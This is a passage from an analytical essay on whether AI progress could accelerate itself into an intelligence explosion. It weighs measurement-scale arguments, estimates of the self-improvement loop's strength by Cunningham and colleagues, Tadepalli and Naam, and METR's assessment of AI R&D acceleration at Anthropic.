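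Each step is open to question. If the best models needed 10²⁷ operations, the first part would shrink from five orders of magnitude to three. A child also starts with a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, and finding an equally good starting point for a machine might take a lot of computing. Even a total of six orders of magnitude, though, would allow a millionfold improvement.

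Independent evidence suggests that software could become much more efficient. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) estimates that current AI uses 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ times the thermodynamic minimum energy for each token it generates. Chips account for only part of this gap. The rest exists because a model performs about a trillion operations per token, and a better algorithm might need far fewer. Nobody knows how many fewer, so researchers may not find large gains even though the estimate shows that physics doesn't rule them out.

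### How early a ceiling slows growth

A distant ceiling can slow growth early if improvements get steadily harder on the way up. Without a ceiling, the accelerating loop with β at 0.4 and λ at 0.5 has a growth rate proportional to A^0.1. One way to add a ceiling is to multiply this rate by the share of the maximum level that remains, as in an ordinary S-curve. Another is to multiply it by the share of the orders of magnitude that remain, so that a system that has risen from 1 to 10⁶, with a ceiling of 10¹², grows at half the rate it would without a ceiling.

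| Ceiling, as a multiple of the start | What slows growth | Efficiency when growth rate peaks | Peak growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | share of level used up | 900 times the start | 1.8 times the start |
| 10⁴ | share of orders of magnitude used up | at the start | no increase |
| 10¹² | share of level used up | 90 billion times | 11 times |
| 10¹² | share of orders of magnitude used up | 45 million times | 2.1 times |

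With the S-curve, growth accelerates until the system is within about a factor of ten of its ceiling. In the other version, even a ceiling ten thousand times above the starting level prevents any acceleration. So the case for a slowdown doesn't require a ceiling near the human level, but it does require evidence that improvements become harder long before the ceiling. How early they become harder matters less if the loop is stronger. With Chan and colleagues' exponents, growth would accelerate until the system was within about a factor of ten of the ceiling, even in the other version.

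Sceptics often point to technologies that are already close to their limits. Large electric motors and power lines waste about a tenth of their energy or less, and signals travel at close to the speed of light. Asterisk's *Moore’s law may be coming to an end* reports that chip progress has stalled or will soon reach physical limits, depending on the measure. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* predicts that algorithms will reach their limits too.

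Physical limits are a good argument against assuming that every part of the economy can keep improving. Once a motor is 95 percent efficient, the only way to get much more out of motors is to build more of them. But other technologies have plenty of room to improve. When it is 10°C colder outside than inside, a perfect heat pump could deliver about 30 units of heat for each unit of electricity, and real ones deliver about four. In this respect, AI chips are more like heat pumps than motors, and nobody has identified a nearby limit for software.

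The nearest well-understood limit, that of silicon chips, would also leave room for AI far beyond human level. A 100-megawatt site uses as much power as five million human brains. On the high estimate of the brain's computation, today's Rubin chips at such a site could match the raw operations of about 14,000 brains, and the best possible silicon chips could match nearly five million. Matching raw operations doesn't guarantee matching intelligence, but it would be a strange coincidence if machines reached their limit just above the human level, since data centres aren't constrained by the size of the birth canal or the energy available from food, as brains are.

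## How the choice of scale can create or hide a slowdown

The best possible silicon chips could do far more computing than today's, but some critics of the intelligence explosion argue that this wouldn't bring much more intelligence, because each further gain in intelligence takes a larger increase in computing than the last.

Thorstad notes that transistor counts rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would also have become 33 million times more intelligent, which he finds implausible. He asks anyone who believes it to explain what "intelligence" means here and why more of it would make machines proportionally better at designing other machines.

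He also cites *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), which compares how much computing power various programs used with how well they performed.

| Field | Measure | Gain from ten times as much computing |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points |
| Protein folding | match with the real structure, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points |
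| Weather, three days ahead | average temperature error | a third of a degree Fahrenheit less |
| BP's offshore oil exploration | share of wells that find oil | 43 percentage points |

In every field, developers had to multiply their computing power to raise performance by a fixed amount. Each year, for example, chess programs used 38 percent more computing power and gained 37.6 rating points. Thorstad concludes that exponential growth in computing power brings at best linear growth in performance on tasks that need intelligence.

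The protein figure comes from only five programs, and all the figures for computing include some gains from software that improved at the same time. Thompson and colleagues cite a finding that a modern chess program could have matched Garry Kasparov, then world champion, on a single 1994 personal computer, whereas IBM's Deep Blue needed a supercomputer. But Deep Blue's designers expected about 200 points from a tenfold increase in speed, so the chess figure is probably roughly right.

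### Ratings and odds

The Elo system converts the gap between two players' ratings into odds. A player rated d points higher should score 10^(d/400) times as much as the opponent, with a draw counting as half a win for each. A gap of 400 points therefore means odds of ten to one.

Chess ratings are logarithmic, so each equal gain in rating multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by the same factor. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* objects to the claim that chess programs have improved only linearly, because linear growth in rating means exponential growth in those odds.

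Suppose a program starts level with an opponent rated 1,500, who never improves, and gains 40 points a year.

| Year | Program's rating | Odds against the opponent | Share of points won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1,900 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 20 | 2,300 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 30 | 2,700 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The rating grows linearly, the odds grow by 26 percent every year, and the share of points won hardly changes after the first decade. So for the same program, one observer could use the odds to report steady exponential progress, and another could use the share of points to report a sharp slowdown.

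The slowdown hypothesis is about percentage growth, which is meaningless for a rating because the rating's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would leave all the odds unchanged, but the program's growth in the first year would fall from 2.7 percent to 1.6 percent. Odds have a true zero, but that doesn't make them the right measure of intelligence.

Part of Thorstad's argument still holds after the change of scale. A tenfold increase in computing adds 242 points, which multiplies a program's strength by about four, so strength still grows less than computing does. The computing used by chess programs has grown a hundred-million-fold since 1957, which at this rate makes them about 70,000 times stronger.

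But Thorstad also infers that if intelligence grows less than proportionally with computing, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing to grow faster than exponentially. This is true if intelligence grows as the logarithm of computing, but not in general. If a program's strength quadruples whenever computing grows tenfold, then 38 percent more computing each year makes programs about 22 percent stronger each year, which is slower than the growth in computing but still exponential.

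Not every measure in the first table is a logarithm. The protein score can't go above 100, and the best program had already reached 92, so the score would have to level off soon even if the programs kept improving quickly.

### Chollet's case for linear progress

In *The Singularity is not coming* (Chollet, 2012), François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, applies a similar argument to science as a whole. He argues that the number of scientists has grown exponentially while understanding has grown only linearly. In his view, physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the fifty years before. He judges progress by the impact of discoveries because he thinks patent counts mostly reflect how many people work in a field.

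To explain the pattern, Chollet simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries of random impact and difficulty. Researchers arrive one after another, and each picks the discoveries that give the most impact for a fixed amount of effort. On average, the first researcher's discoveries had an impact of 801 points, the second's 310 and the third's 246. Chollet then modelled an AI that gets faster with each discovery, while the impact of its discoveries shrinks by a constant factor. Its total knowledge approaches a ceiling, so the AI stops getting faster and its progress falls towards zero.

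The fading follows from the constant factor, as in Chalmers's example of gains that halve each time. Chollet's simulation doesn't support a constant factor, at least at the start. If impact had kept falling as steeply as it did between the first two researchers, the third would have scored only about 120. Chollet also accepts that an AI's progress could be exponential at first if enough big discoveries remained, which is compatible with a very large temporary acceleration.

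In a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, Chollet argued more broadly that civilisation already improves its own problem-solving ability, but that its progress has been linear because bottlenecks and diminishing returns cancel out the feedback. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, answers that world GDP has grown exponentially.

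Chollet measures science by its impact, while MIRI looks at GDP, the output of goods and services. Scientific understanding could grow linearly while GDP grows exponentially, and MIRI broadly accepts that recent scientific progress has been linear, though it blames bureaucracy. Neither scale settles the dispute. Chollet's measure of impact rests largely on his own judgement. GDP grew partly because there were more workers and machines, so its growth doesn't show that technology could sustain an acceleration by itself.

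Chollet also argued that people with exceptionally high IQs don't achieve proportionally exceptional things. MIRI replies that all human brains are much alike, so we can't infer much from differences between people about what a very different mind could do. For example, humans reached the Moon even though the cleverest chimpanzees can't build rockets. This is a good answer to the claim that human variation sets a limit, but it leaves open how quickly returns diminish beyond the human level.

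Chollet's current argument starts from his 2019 definition of intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills on unfamiliar tasks, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* explains. In March 2026 he described intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper bound, and compared improving it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller. He thinks machines will also have advantages in speed and memory, but that people can get most of these from their tools.

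If intelligence is a ratio with a maximum, its growth must eventually slow. The practical gains would shrink too, so the slowdown wouldn't be just an effect of the scale. If people already learned with 90 percent of the best possible efficiency, a perfect learner would need only 10 percent fewer examples. But nobody has measured how close people are to the maximum, and a machine that learned no better than a person could still work much faster. MIRI guesses that speeding up AI researchers' brains a thousandfold might speed up AI progress 50-fold, even without faster computers for their experiments.

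### What survives a change of scale

A scale can also hide an acceleration. Suppose researchers track the accelerating loop, with β at 0.4 and λ at 0.5, using an index that starts at 100 and rises by 10 points whenever efficiency doubles. After five doublings, the index's percentage growth rate is about 6 percent lower than at the start. After ten, efficiency is growing at twice its original rate, so the index is gaining points twice as fast. But the index has also doubled, to 200, so its percentage growth rate is back to where it started. The index shows growth slowing slightly and then recovering, although the loop was accelerating the whole time.

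The singularity, however, appears on both scales. Efficiency in this loop passes every finite level within seven and a half years. Each doubling adds 10 points to the index, so the index does the same by that date. Ord calls two measures "similar" if, whenever one grows without limit, so does the other. Switching between similar measures can make growth look faster or slower, but it can't create a singularity, remove one or change its date.

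This test is useful for a mathematical model but doesn't help much with the practical dispute, because whether the growth rate rises or falls at finite levels can still depend on the scale.

### Perfect reliability and infinite time horizons

A singularity in one measure can disappear when progress is plotted on another measure that has a maximum. Suppose an AI system has a 10 percent chance of failing in any hour of work, and its developers reduce that chance by one percentage point a month.

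| Month | Hourly reliability | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 hours |
| 5 | 95% | 20 hours |
| 8 | 98% | 50 hours |
| 9 | 99% | 100 hours |
| 10 | 100% | infinite |

The time between failures grows by 11 percent in the first month, doubles in the ninth and becomes infinite in the tenth, while reliability rises to 100 percent. Ord compares this to an early mathematical description of a black hole, which had a singularity at the black hole's edge only because of the coordinates it used. Real systems rarely become perfectly reliable, but the table shows that growth in the time between failures can accelerate long before that point, even when reliability improves at a steady pace.

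The choice of scale also matters for time horizons, a widely used measure of AI progress from METR. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, such as 50 percent. If an AI had a constant 10 percent chance of failing in each hour of a task, its 50 percent time horizon would be about 7 hours. With a 1 percent chance, the horizon would be about 69 hours, and with a 0.1 percent chance, about 690 hours. In practice, longer tasks may also be harder in other ways.

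Thorstad wrote in 2024 that nobody had supplied a plausible measure of intelligence that showed consistent exponential growth. METR published one the next year, the time horizon. It measures growth better than a chess rating does because it has a true zero and a doubling has a clear practical meaning. Longer horizons could strengthen the self-improvement loop by letting AI do more research without supervision.

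But even faster-than-exponential growth in time horizons wouldn't show that an intelligence explosion was happening, because it could come from removing the last few sources of error. An infinite horizon would mean only that the AI could do the kinds of tasks in METR's tests perfectly at any length. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out, such an AI might still be uncreative or need far more examples than a person to learn something new. The horizon also measures how long a task takes a person, not the AI, so it can grow without any round of AI development getting shorter. For the same reason, slower growth in time horizons wouldn't show that AI progress as a whole had slowed, since AI could still be getting faster and cheaper at the same tasks.

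### Problems solved, economic value and research output

Counting the problems AI has solved avoids an abstract scale, but the count depends on how difficult the available problems are. If their difficulty is spread evenly over many orders of magnitude, each tenfold gain in ability lets AI solve about the same number of new ones. If many lie just beyond what AI can do, a small gain lets it solve them all at once. Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who contrasts a 2023 model that couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers with the recent solution of a Millennium Prize problem. A count of Millennium problems solved by AI would have stayed at zero for almost all of that time and then jumped, even if ability had grown smoothly.

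Economic value can grow faster or slower than ability. Thompson and colleagues found that the cost of the computers running chess programs peaked in 1996 and 1997, when Deep Blue played Kasparov, and then fell. Programs kept getting stronger, but developers apparently saw less reason to pay for extra strength once machines could beat everyone. In oil exploration, extra accuracy stayed valuable. An offshore well costs about $650 million on average, so raising the success rate by one percentage point is worth about $6.5 million per well. BP increased its computing power 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. Linear gains can justify exponential growth in computing power if computing keeps getting cheaper, but Thompson and colleagues expect progress in many fields to slow as Moore's law weakens.

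Research output matters most for the slowdown hypothesis, because the self-improvement loop depends on how much AI progress each system can produce. One way to measure it is by the number of human researchers needed to do the same work. This measure has a true zero and fits directly into the growth equation, but it breaks down when no number of people could do the work. MIRI recalls a game in which Kasparov beat thousands of players who chose their moves together online. If an AI had an idea that no group of average researchers would ever have, it would count as infinitely many of them, even though its ability was finite.

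It also matters whether we measure research output per year or per unit of input. Smith reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress had accelerated, but that each unit of progress cost more research spending than the last. Both can be true if spending grew fast enough. Progress per year is the most useful measure for predicting when AI will reach a certain level, but it can't show whether the acceleration is self-sustaining.

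## Estimates of how strong the loop is today

Whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration depends on how much each improvement in AI adds to the research behind the next one. Naam, Tadepalli, and Cunningham and colleagues published estimates of this effect in September or October 2026. Naam finds the loop five to ten times too weak to sustain acceleration, while Tadepalli finds it about strong enough, but they didn't measure quite the same thing.

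### The 15 percent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers and check whether the product is above 1:

returns to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The paper estimates the returns to research, r, with a common shortcut, dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. It assumes that efficiency tripled every year. Research effort, measured as staff and compute, also grew about threefold a year, so r is ln 3 / ln 3, or about 1.

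One estimate of how capability responds to efficiency compares models' training compute with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Doubling the compute adds about 4.5 points, or 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. The estimate assumes that doubling efficiency helps as much as doubling compute.

With r at 1, research effort has to double whenever efficiency doubles, or growth slows. Each doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 ECI points, so a 4.5-point gain has to double research effort. That is about 15 percent more research effort per point with continuous compounding, or 17 percent without it. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15 percent more productive.

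Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each one-point gain in a model's score actually raises engineers' productivity by about 9 percent. Their baseline is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. They assume that AI gave engineers roughly no benefit at that time, since a METR experiment found that it made programmers slower. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 16 successive increases of 9 percent multiply to about four.

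This estimate puts the loop's strength at about 0.56, where 1 is the threshold. For the loop to have reached the threshold over the whole period, those 16 points would have had to make research almost twelve times as productive.

### How reliable is the 9 percent?

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would lower the increase to between 2 and 4 percent per point. The fourfold figure also comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so it doesn't quite match the 16 points.

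A more basic problem is that research also needs compute. If researchers account for a third of research spending, as Ho and Whitfill guess, making them four times as productive multiplies total research effort by only about 1.6 if σ is 1. That works out to an increase of about 3 percent per ECI point.

The 9 percent figure might also be too low for the present, because it is an average over more than a year. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. The average would still be 9 percent, but each of the last four points would have added about 19 percent, enough to pass the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is probably rising. They point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

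The threshold is no more certain than the 9 percent. The table shows how the threshold changes with the estimate of algorithmic progress, assuming research effort still triples every year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | r | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (main training, small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (main training, largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (Cunningham and colleagues' choice) | 1 | 15% |
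| 10-fold (whole process of building a model) | 2.1 | 7% |

In the last row, 9 percent would already be enough. But the calculation leaves out growth in the compute used to run AI researchers, which has recently been very fast at OpenAI. Including it would make research effort grow faster, which would lower r and raise the threshold. The choice of the ECI as a scale does not affect the result. If every ECI point were half as large, a doubling of efficiency would add twice as many points, but each would add half as much to research.

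Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a way to estimate the response without a survey. Older studies of how developers can trade training compute for inference compute imply that one more ECI point is worth about 15 to 30 percent more AI labour. If a company spends its research budget efficiently, the effect on its research is that percentage multiplied by the share of the budget spent on running AI researchers. For the effect to reach 15 percent, the share would have to be at least half by the higher estimate, and by the lower estimate even the entire budget would fall just short. No company publishes this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low compared with the shares for staff and experiments, which is further evidence that the loop is below its threshold.

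### Tadepalli's two conditions

Cunningham and colleagues treat capability as a single number. Tadepalli keeps capability (the share of research tasks AI can do) apart from efficiency, measured here as the work AI does per unit of compute on those tasks. An explosion that relies on software alone has to meet a condition for each:

- **Efficiency returns:** r_E = λη / β > 1
- **Capability returns:** r_C = λμ / ((1 − σ)β) > 1

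As before, λ accounts for duplicated research, β accounts for ideas getting harder to find, and σ measures how easily one research task can replace another. When the overall level of AI technology rises by 1 percent, efficiency rises by η percent and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ percent. In the long run, the smaller of the two returns determines whether growth speeds up or slows down.

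Suppose a lab has 1,000 human researchers and enough compute to run AI labour equivalent to another 10,000. If σ is 0.61 and AI can do only four fifths of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour can't make research more than about 62 times as fast as it would be with people alone. That limit rises only if AI can do more of the tasks. Automating more tasks doesn't add AI labour, though, so the lab still can't produce more than 11,000 human researchers would. Once AI can do about 91 percent of the tasks, automating the rest adds nothing until better efficiency provides more AI labour.

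Nobody can observe η, μ or β directly, so Tadepalli rewrites both conditions in terms of growth rates:

- r_E = g_E / g_R
- r_C = k s g_H / ((1 − σ) g_R)

| Input | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| g_E, growth in efficiency | 0.92 (2.5-fold a year) | 0.42–2.02 |
| g_R, growth in research staff | 0.86 (2.4-fold a year) | 0.64–1.15 |
| g_H, growth in METR's time horizon | 1.93 (doubles every 131 days) | 1.57–2.36 |
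| s, share of horizon growth due to software | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 |
| k, conversion from time horizon to tasks | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 |
| σ, substitution between tasks | 0.61 | 0–0.83 |

The efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. The capability returns are (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93)/(0.39 × 0.86), or 3.45 when calculated from the unrounded inputs.

The best evidence on efficiency comes from the prices of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. These prices suggest that the inference compute needed to reach a given score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell about 3.2-fold a year. This estimate alone would put the efficiency returns at 1.36. But it relies on a few models over a short period, so Tadepalli combines it with three estimates based on training, which lower the result.

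For capability, Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task that would take a person up to a certain time, called the time horizon, but no task that would take longer. The value of k then depends on how research work is spread across tasks of different lengths. With k at 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI do 60 percent of the work that only people could do before.

This figure comes from 96 of METR's test tasks, and nobody knows whether AI research has a similar mix of task lengths. A long research task may also need skills that a long test task doesn't, such as judging which question to ask. With k at the bottom of its range, the capability returns would fall to about 1.4, still above the threshold.

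### What the 49 percent means

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each with different values drawn from the ranges in the table.

| | Baseline | Median of simulations | 95% interval | Share above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |

The median for capability is well below the baseline because the baseline values of k and σ are towards the top of their ranges. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the simulations. Only the capability condition held in another 37 percent, only the efficiency condition in 7 percent, and neither in the remaining 7 percent.

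Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an intelligence explosion. It is close to half mostly because the estimate for efficiency is close to 1 and the simulated values spread out on both sides. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80 percent of the simulations, so it is the more likely obstacle. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. According to Tadepalli, knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs together.

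The model's biggest omission is compute for training and experiments. It includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, so it can't show whether those researchers would have enough chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli also measures research effort by staff alone. Using Ho and Whitfill's combined measure of OpenAI's staff and compute instead, which grew about 3.2-fold a year, lowers the efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.79 and the capability returns to about 2.6. A reasonable change to one input therefore moves the central estimate from just above the threshold to clearly below it.

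The capability estimate could also be too high if agents' time horizon is growing more slowly on real research than on METR's tests. Agents at OpenAI complete much shorter research tasks than those tests would suggest, but this gap alone doesn't affect the estimate, because Tadepalli's formula uses the time horizon's growth rate, not its length. Naam notes that the agents' results in July 2026 were similar to their average for January to July. The tasks got harder over those months, so the agents may still have improved. If their time horizon on real research took longer than about 450 days to double, the capability returns would fall below 1.

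### Naam's five to ten times

Naam concludes that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its strength at 0.1 to 0.2 in the terms used above. He calls this estimate tentative and says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

Cunningham and colleagues' second method gives the same range if AI labour accounts for 10 percent of a company's research spending. One more ECI point would then raise research effort by 1.5 to 3 percent, compared with the 15 percent required. Naam's figure is therefore plausible for research that still relies mainly on people and experiments.

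He also makes the stronger claim that the loop would probably remain too weak even if AI did all the research, because improvements to AI face diminishing returns at every step. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam explains how much depends on how steeply returns diminish. If output grows as input raised to some exponent, doubling the output takes four times the input when the exponent is 0.5, 32 times when it is 0.2 and 1,024 times when it is 0.1.

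This exponent is λ when applied to the number of researchers. With β at 0.4, the accelerating loop has an r of 1.25 if λ is 0.5, 0.5 if λ is 0.2, and 0.25 if λ is 0.1. Chan and colleagues put λ at the other extreme, at 1.40. If Naam is right about the exponent, their explosion doesn't happen.

The evidence for such a low exponent is weaker than the evidence that the loop is weak today. Much of the evidence for the exponent comes from curves that plot a model's test score against the compute it uses while answering. Naam observes that many of these curves look roughly logarithmic. But a percentage score has a maximum, so the shape of the curve depends on the scale used for the score. If a model's score rises from 50 to 90 percent in steps of 10 points, one for each tenfold increase in compute, the curve looks logarithmic. The odds of a correct answer, however, rise 1.5-fold with the first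 increase and 2.25-fold with the last. Neither measure shows how much useful research the extra compute would produce.

A curve fitted to a narrow range of data may also predict output poorly for much larger numbers of agents. Suppose output is proportional to the number of agents raised to the power of 0.1. A logarithmic curve that matches the first tenfold increase in agents is off by only about 4 percent after a hundredfold increase, an error that noise could easily hide. After a billionfold increase, the true output is more than twice what the curve predicts. Even so, an exponent of 0.1 would still be far too low for the loop.

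Noah Smith is agnostic and thinks Naam's case has to rest on many assumptions. In *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Smith also describes an economic model that Garicano and Imas use to conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Their conclusion supports Naam's view that returns are diminishing but doesn't show whether they diminish fast enough to stop the loop.

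### Why the estimates differ

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Tadepalli | Naam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength (threshold 1) | about 0.56 | 1.07 for efficiency, 3.45 for capability | 0.1–0.2 |
| Held fixed | human labour and compute | human researchers and compute for running AI | hardware and investment, which he treats as separate loops |
| Main data | a survey of Anthropic engineers, ECI scores, growth of staff and chips | METR's time horizons, prices of open-weight models, growth of staff | OpenAI's research records, studies of how results improve with more compute or agents |
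| What decides the result | gain in research effort per ECI point | rate of efficiency progress | how steeply returns diminish |

The estimates differ most in timing. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much improvements in AI have helped research since early 2025, while people were still doing much of the work. Tadepalli's conditions describe where the loop is heading if current trends continue until AI does almost all of the research. The loop could therefore be far too weak now and still become strong enough later.

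In Tadepalli's model, total research labour is human labour plus AI labour, as long as AI can do more tasks than it has the labour for. A 1 percent gain in efficiency then raises only AI labour, by 1 percent, so the strength of the loop is the efficiency returns multiplied by AI's share of the total.

| AI's share of research labour | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.54 |
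| 90% | 0.96 |
| 100% | 1.07 |

A measurement of this loop would fall in Naam's range if AI provided a tenth of the labour, and would almost exactly match Cunningham and colleagues' figure if AI provided half. The loop passes its threshold only when AI provides more than about 93 percent of the labour.

The important disagreement is therefore about why the loop is weak today. If it is weak mainly because people still do much of the research, it will get stronger as AI takes over more of the work. Naam believes the main reason is steep diminishing returns, which automation wouldn't fix.

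Naam's best data mostly support the first explanation. For example, Anthropic reports that AI collaborates on or leads more than 90 percent of its research and development tasks but completes none of them entirely on its own. This shows that people are still necessary, but it is weak evidence of how fast returns would diminish without them. The estimates of r are better evidence of that, but they are too close to 1 and too uncertain to show which side is right.

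### How a loop below the threshold still speeds up progress

Suppose more staff and chips would by themselves make efficiency grow at a steady rate, and the loop has a strength of 0.5. The extra efficiency adds half the original growth rate, that growth adds a quarter of the original rate, and so on, so the total approaches 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 times the original rate. For any strength below 1, the loop eventually multiplies the growth rate by 1/(1 − strength).

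| Strength of the loop | Growth rate multiplied by | Threefold growth a year becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 3.4-fold |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 3.9-fold |
| 0.56 | 2.3 | 12-fold |
| 0.9 | 10 | 59,000-fold |

The last row is unrealistic, because growth takes longer to build up when the loop is near its threshold, and software would probably approach a ceiling first. The loops in the second and third rows are both below the threshold, but the difference between them matters a great deal in practice. AI raises the growth rate of efficiency by at most a quarter on Naam's estimate, but eventually more than doubles it on Cunningham and colleagues' estimate.

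All of this extra speed depends on staff and chips continuing to grow. If they stopped growing, progress would slow, though less sharply than it would without AI. With λ and β both at 0.5, each doubling of efficiency would take 41 percent longer than the last if AI didn't help, and 16 percent longer with a loop strength of 0.56.

Progress can also accelerate while the loop is strengthening but still below its threshold. If its strength rose from 0.2 to 0.6, the growth rate would eventually double. METR's guess that AI caused about 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress is therefore compatible with a loop that can't yet sustain itself. Naam adds that, according to Anthropic, more powerful AI has been key to maintaining the current pace of progress. Some of AI's contribution may therefore offset the growing difficulty of research and not show up as acceleration.

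## What has been measured and what would settle the question

The most direct evidence on how much AI speeds up its own development comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports on eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, also held about fifteen interviews with employees. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

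### METR's findings at Anthropic

METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If AECI gains about the same number of points with each doubling of training compute, as the public index does, a faster rise in scores means faster percentage growth.

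Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October. Other choices in the analysis change the figure more. Bot Mutiny gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

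METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but considers this very uncertain. AI mostly assists Anthropic's researchers and makes few contributions entirely on its own. METR also saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. It has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

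Outsiders can't check most of these conclusions because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks".

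The redactions leave the cause of the acceleration much less certain than the acceleration itself. METR's access was still valuable because Anthropic's public account had been too cautious. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the company's August risk report "overall understates" the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

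### Other explanations for the faster pace

A one-off jump can look like faster growth. Suppose scores normally rise by 15 points a year, and one year a switch to a much larger model adds another 10. Scores rise by 25 points that year, so progress seems to have sped up 1.7-fold, but the next year they rise by 15 again.

Anthropic introduced a larger family of models, Mythos, in 2026. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replotted METR's data and found that a jump with Mythos doesn't fit alone, but fits quite well if the slope also becomes 1.63 times as steep. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, likewise thinks a jump could explain the public models but not the unreleased ones. Both arguments rest on a handful of models, so the size of the acceleration beyond the jump is uncertain.

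A new training method could also explain the change. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, on LessWrong, points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor, but not until late 2025. Each company sped up only once, so Anthropic may have benefited from reasoning training later. If reasoning had caused one acceleration and AI assistance a second, we might expect the leading models to be improving four times as fast as they were originally.

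Other data also suggest that reasoning is important. Epoch AI found evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability. Separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit the data best, with reasoning models making a one-off jump and then improving two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models.

This kind of acceleration could fade. Reasoning models depend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the approaches that work. A developer that uses 1 percent of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount 50-fold by reallocating compute it already has. Once it uses half, further growth depends mainly on increasing total training compute. METR's finding that training compute didn't grow faster may not rule out a shift to reinforcement learning, since a developer can reallocate compute without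 changing the total.

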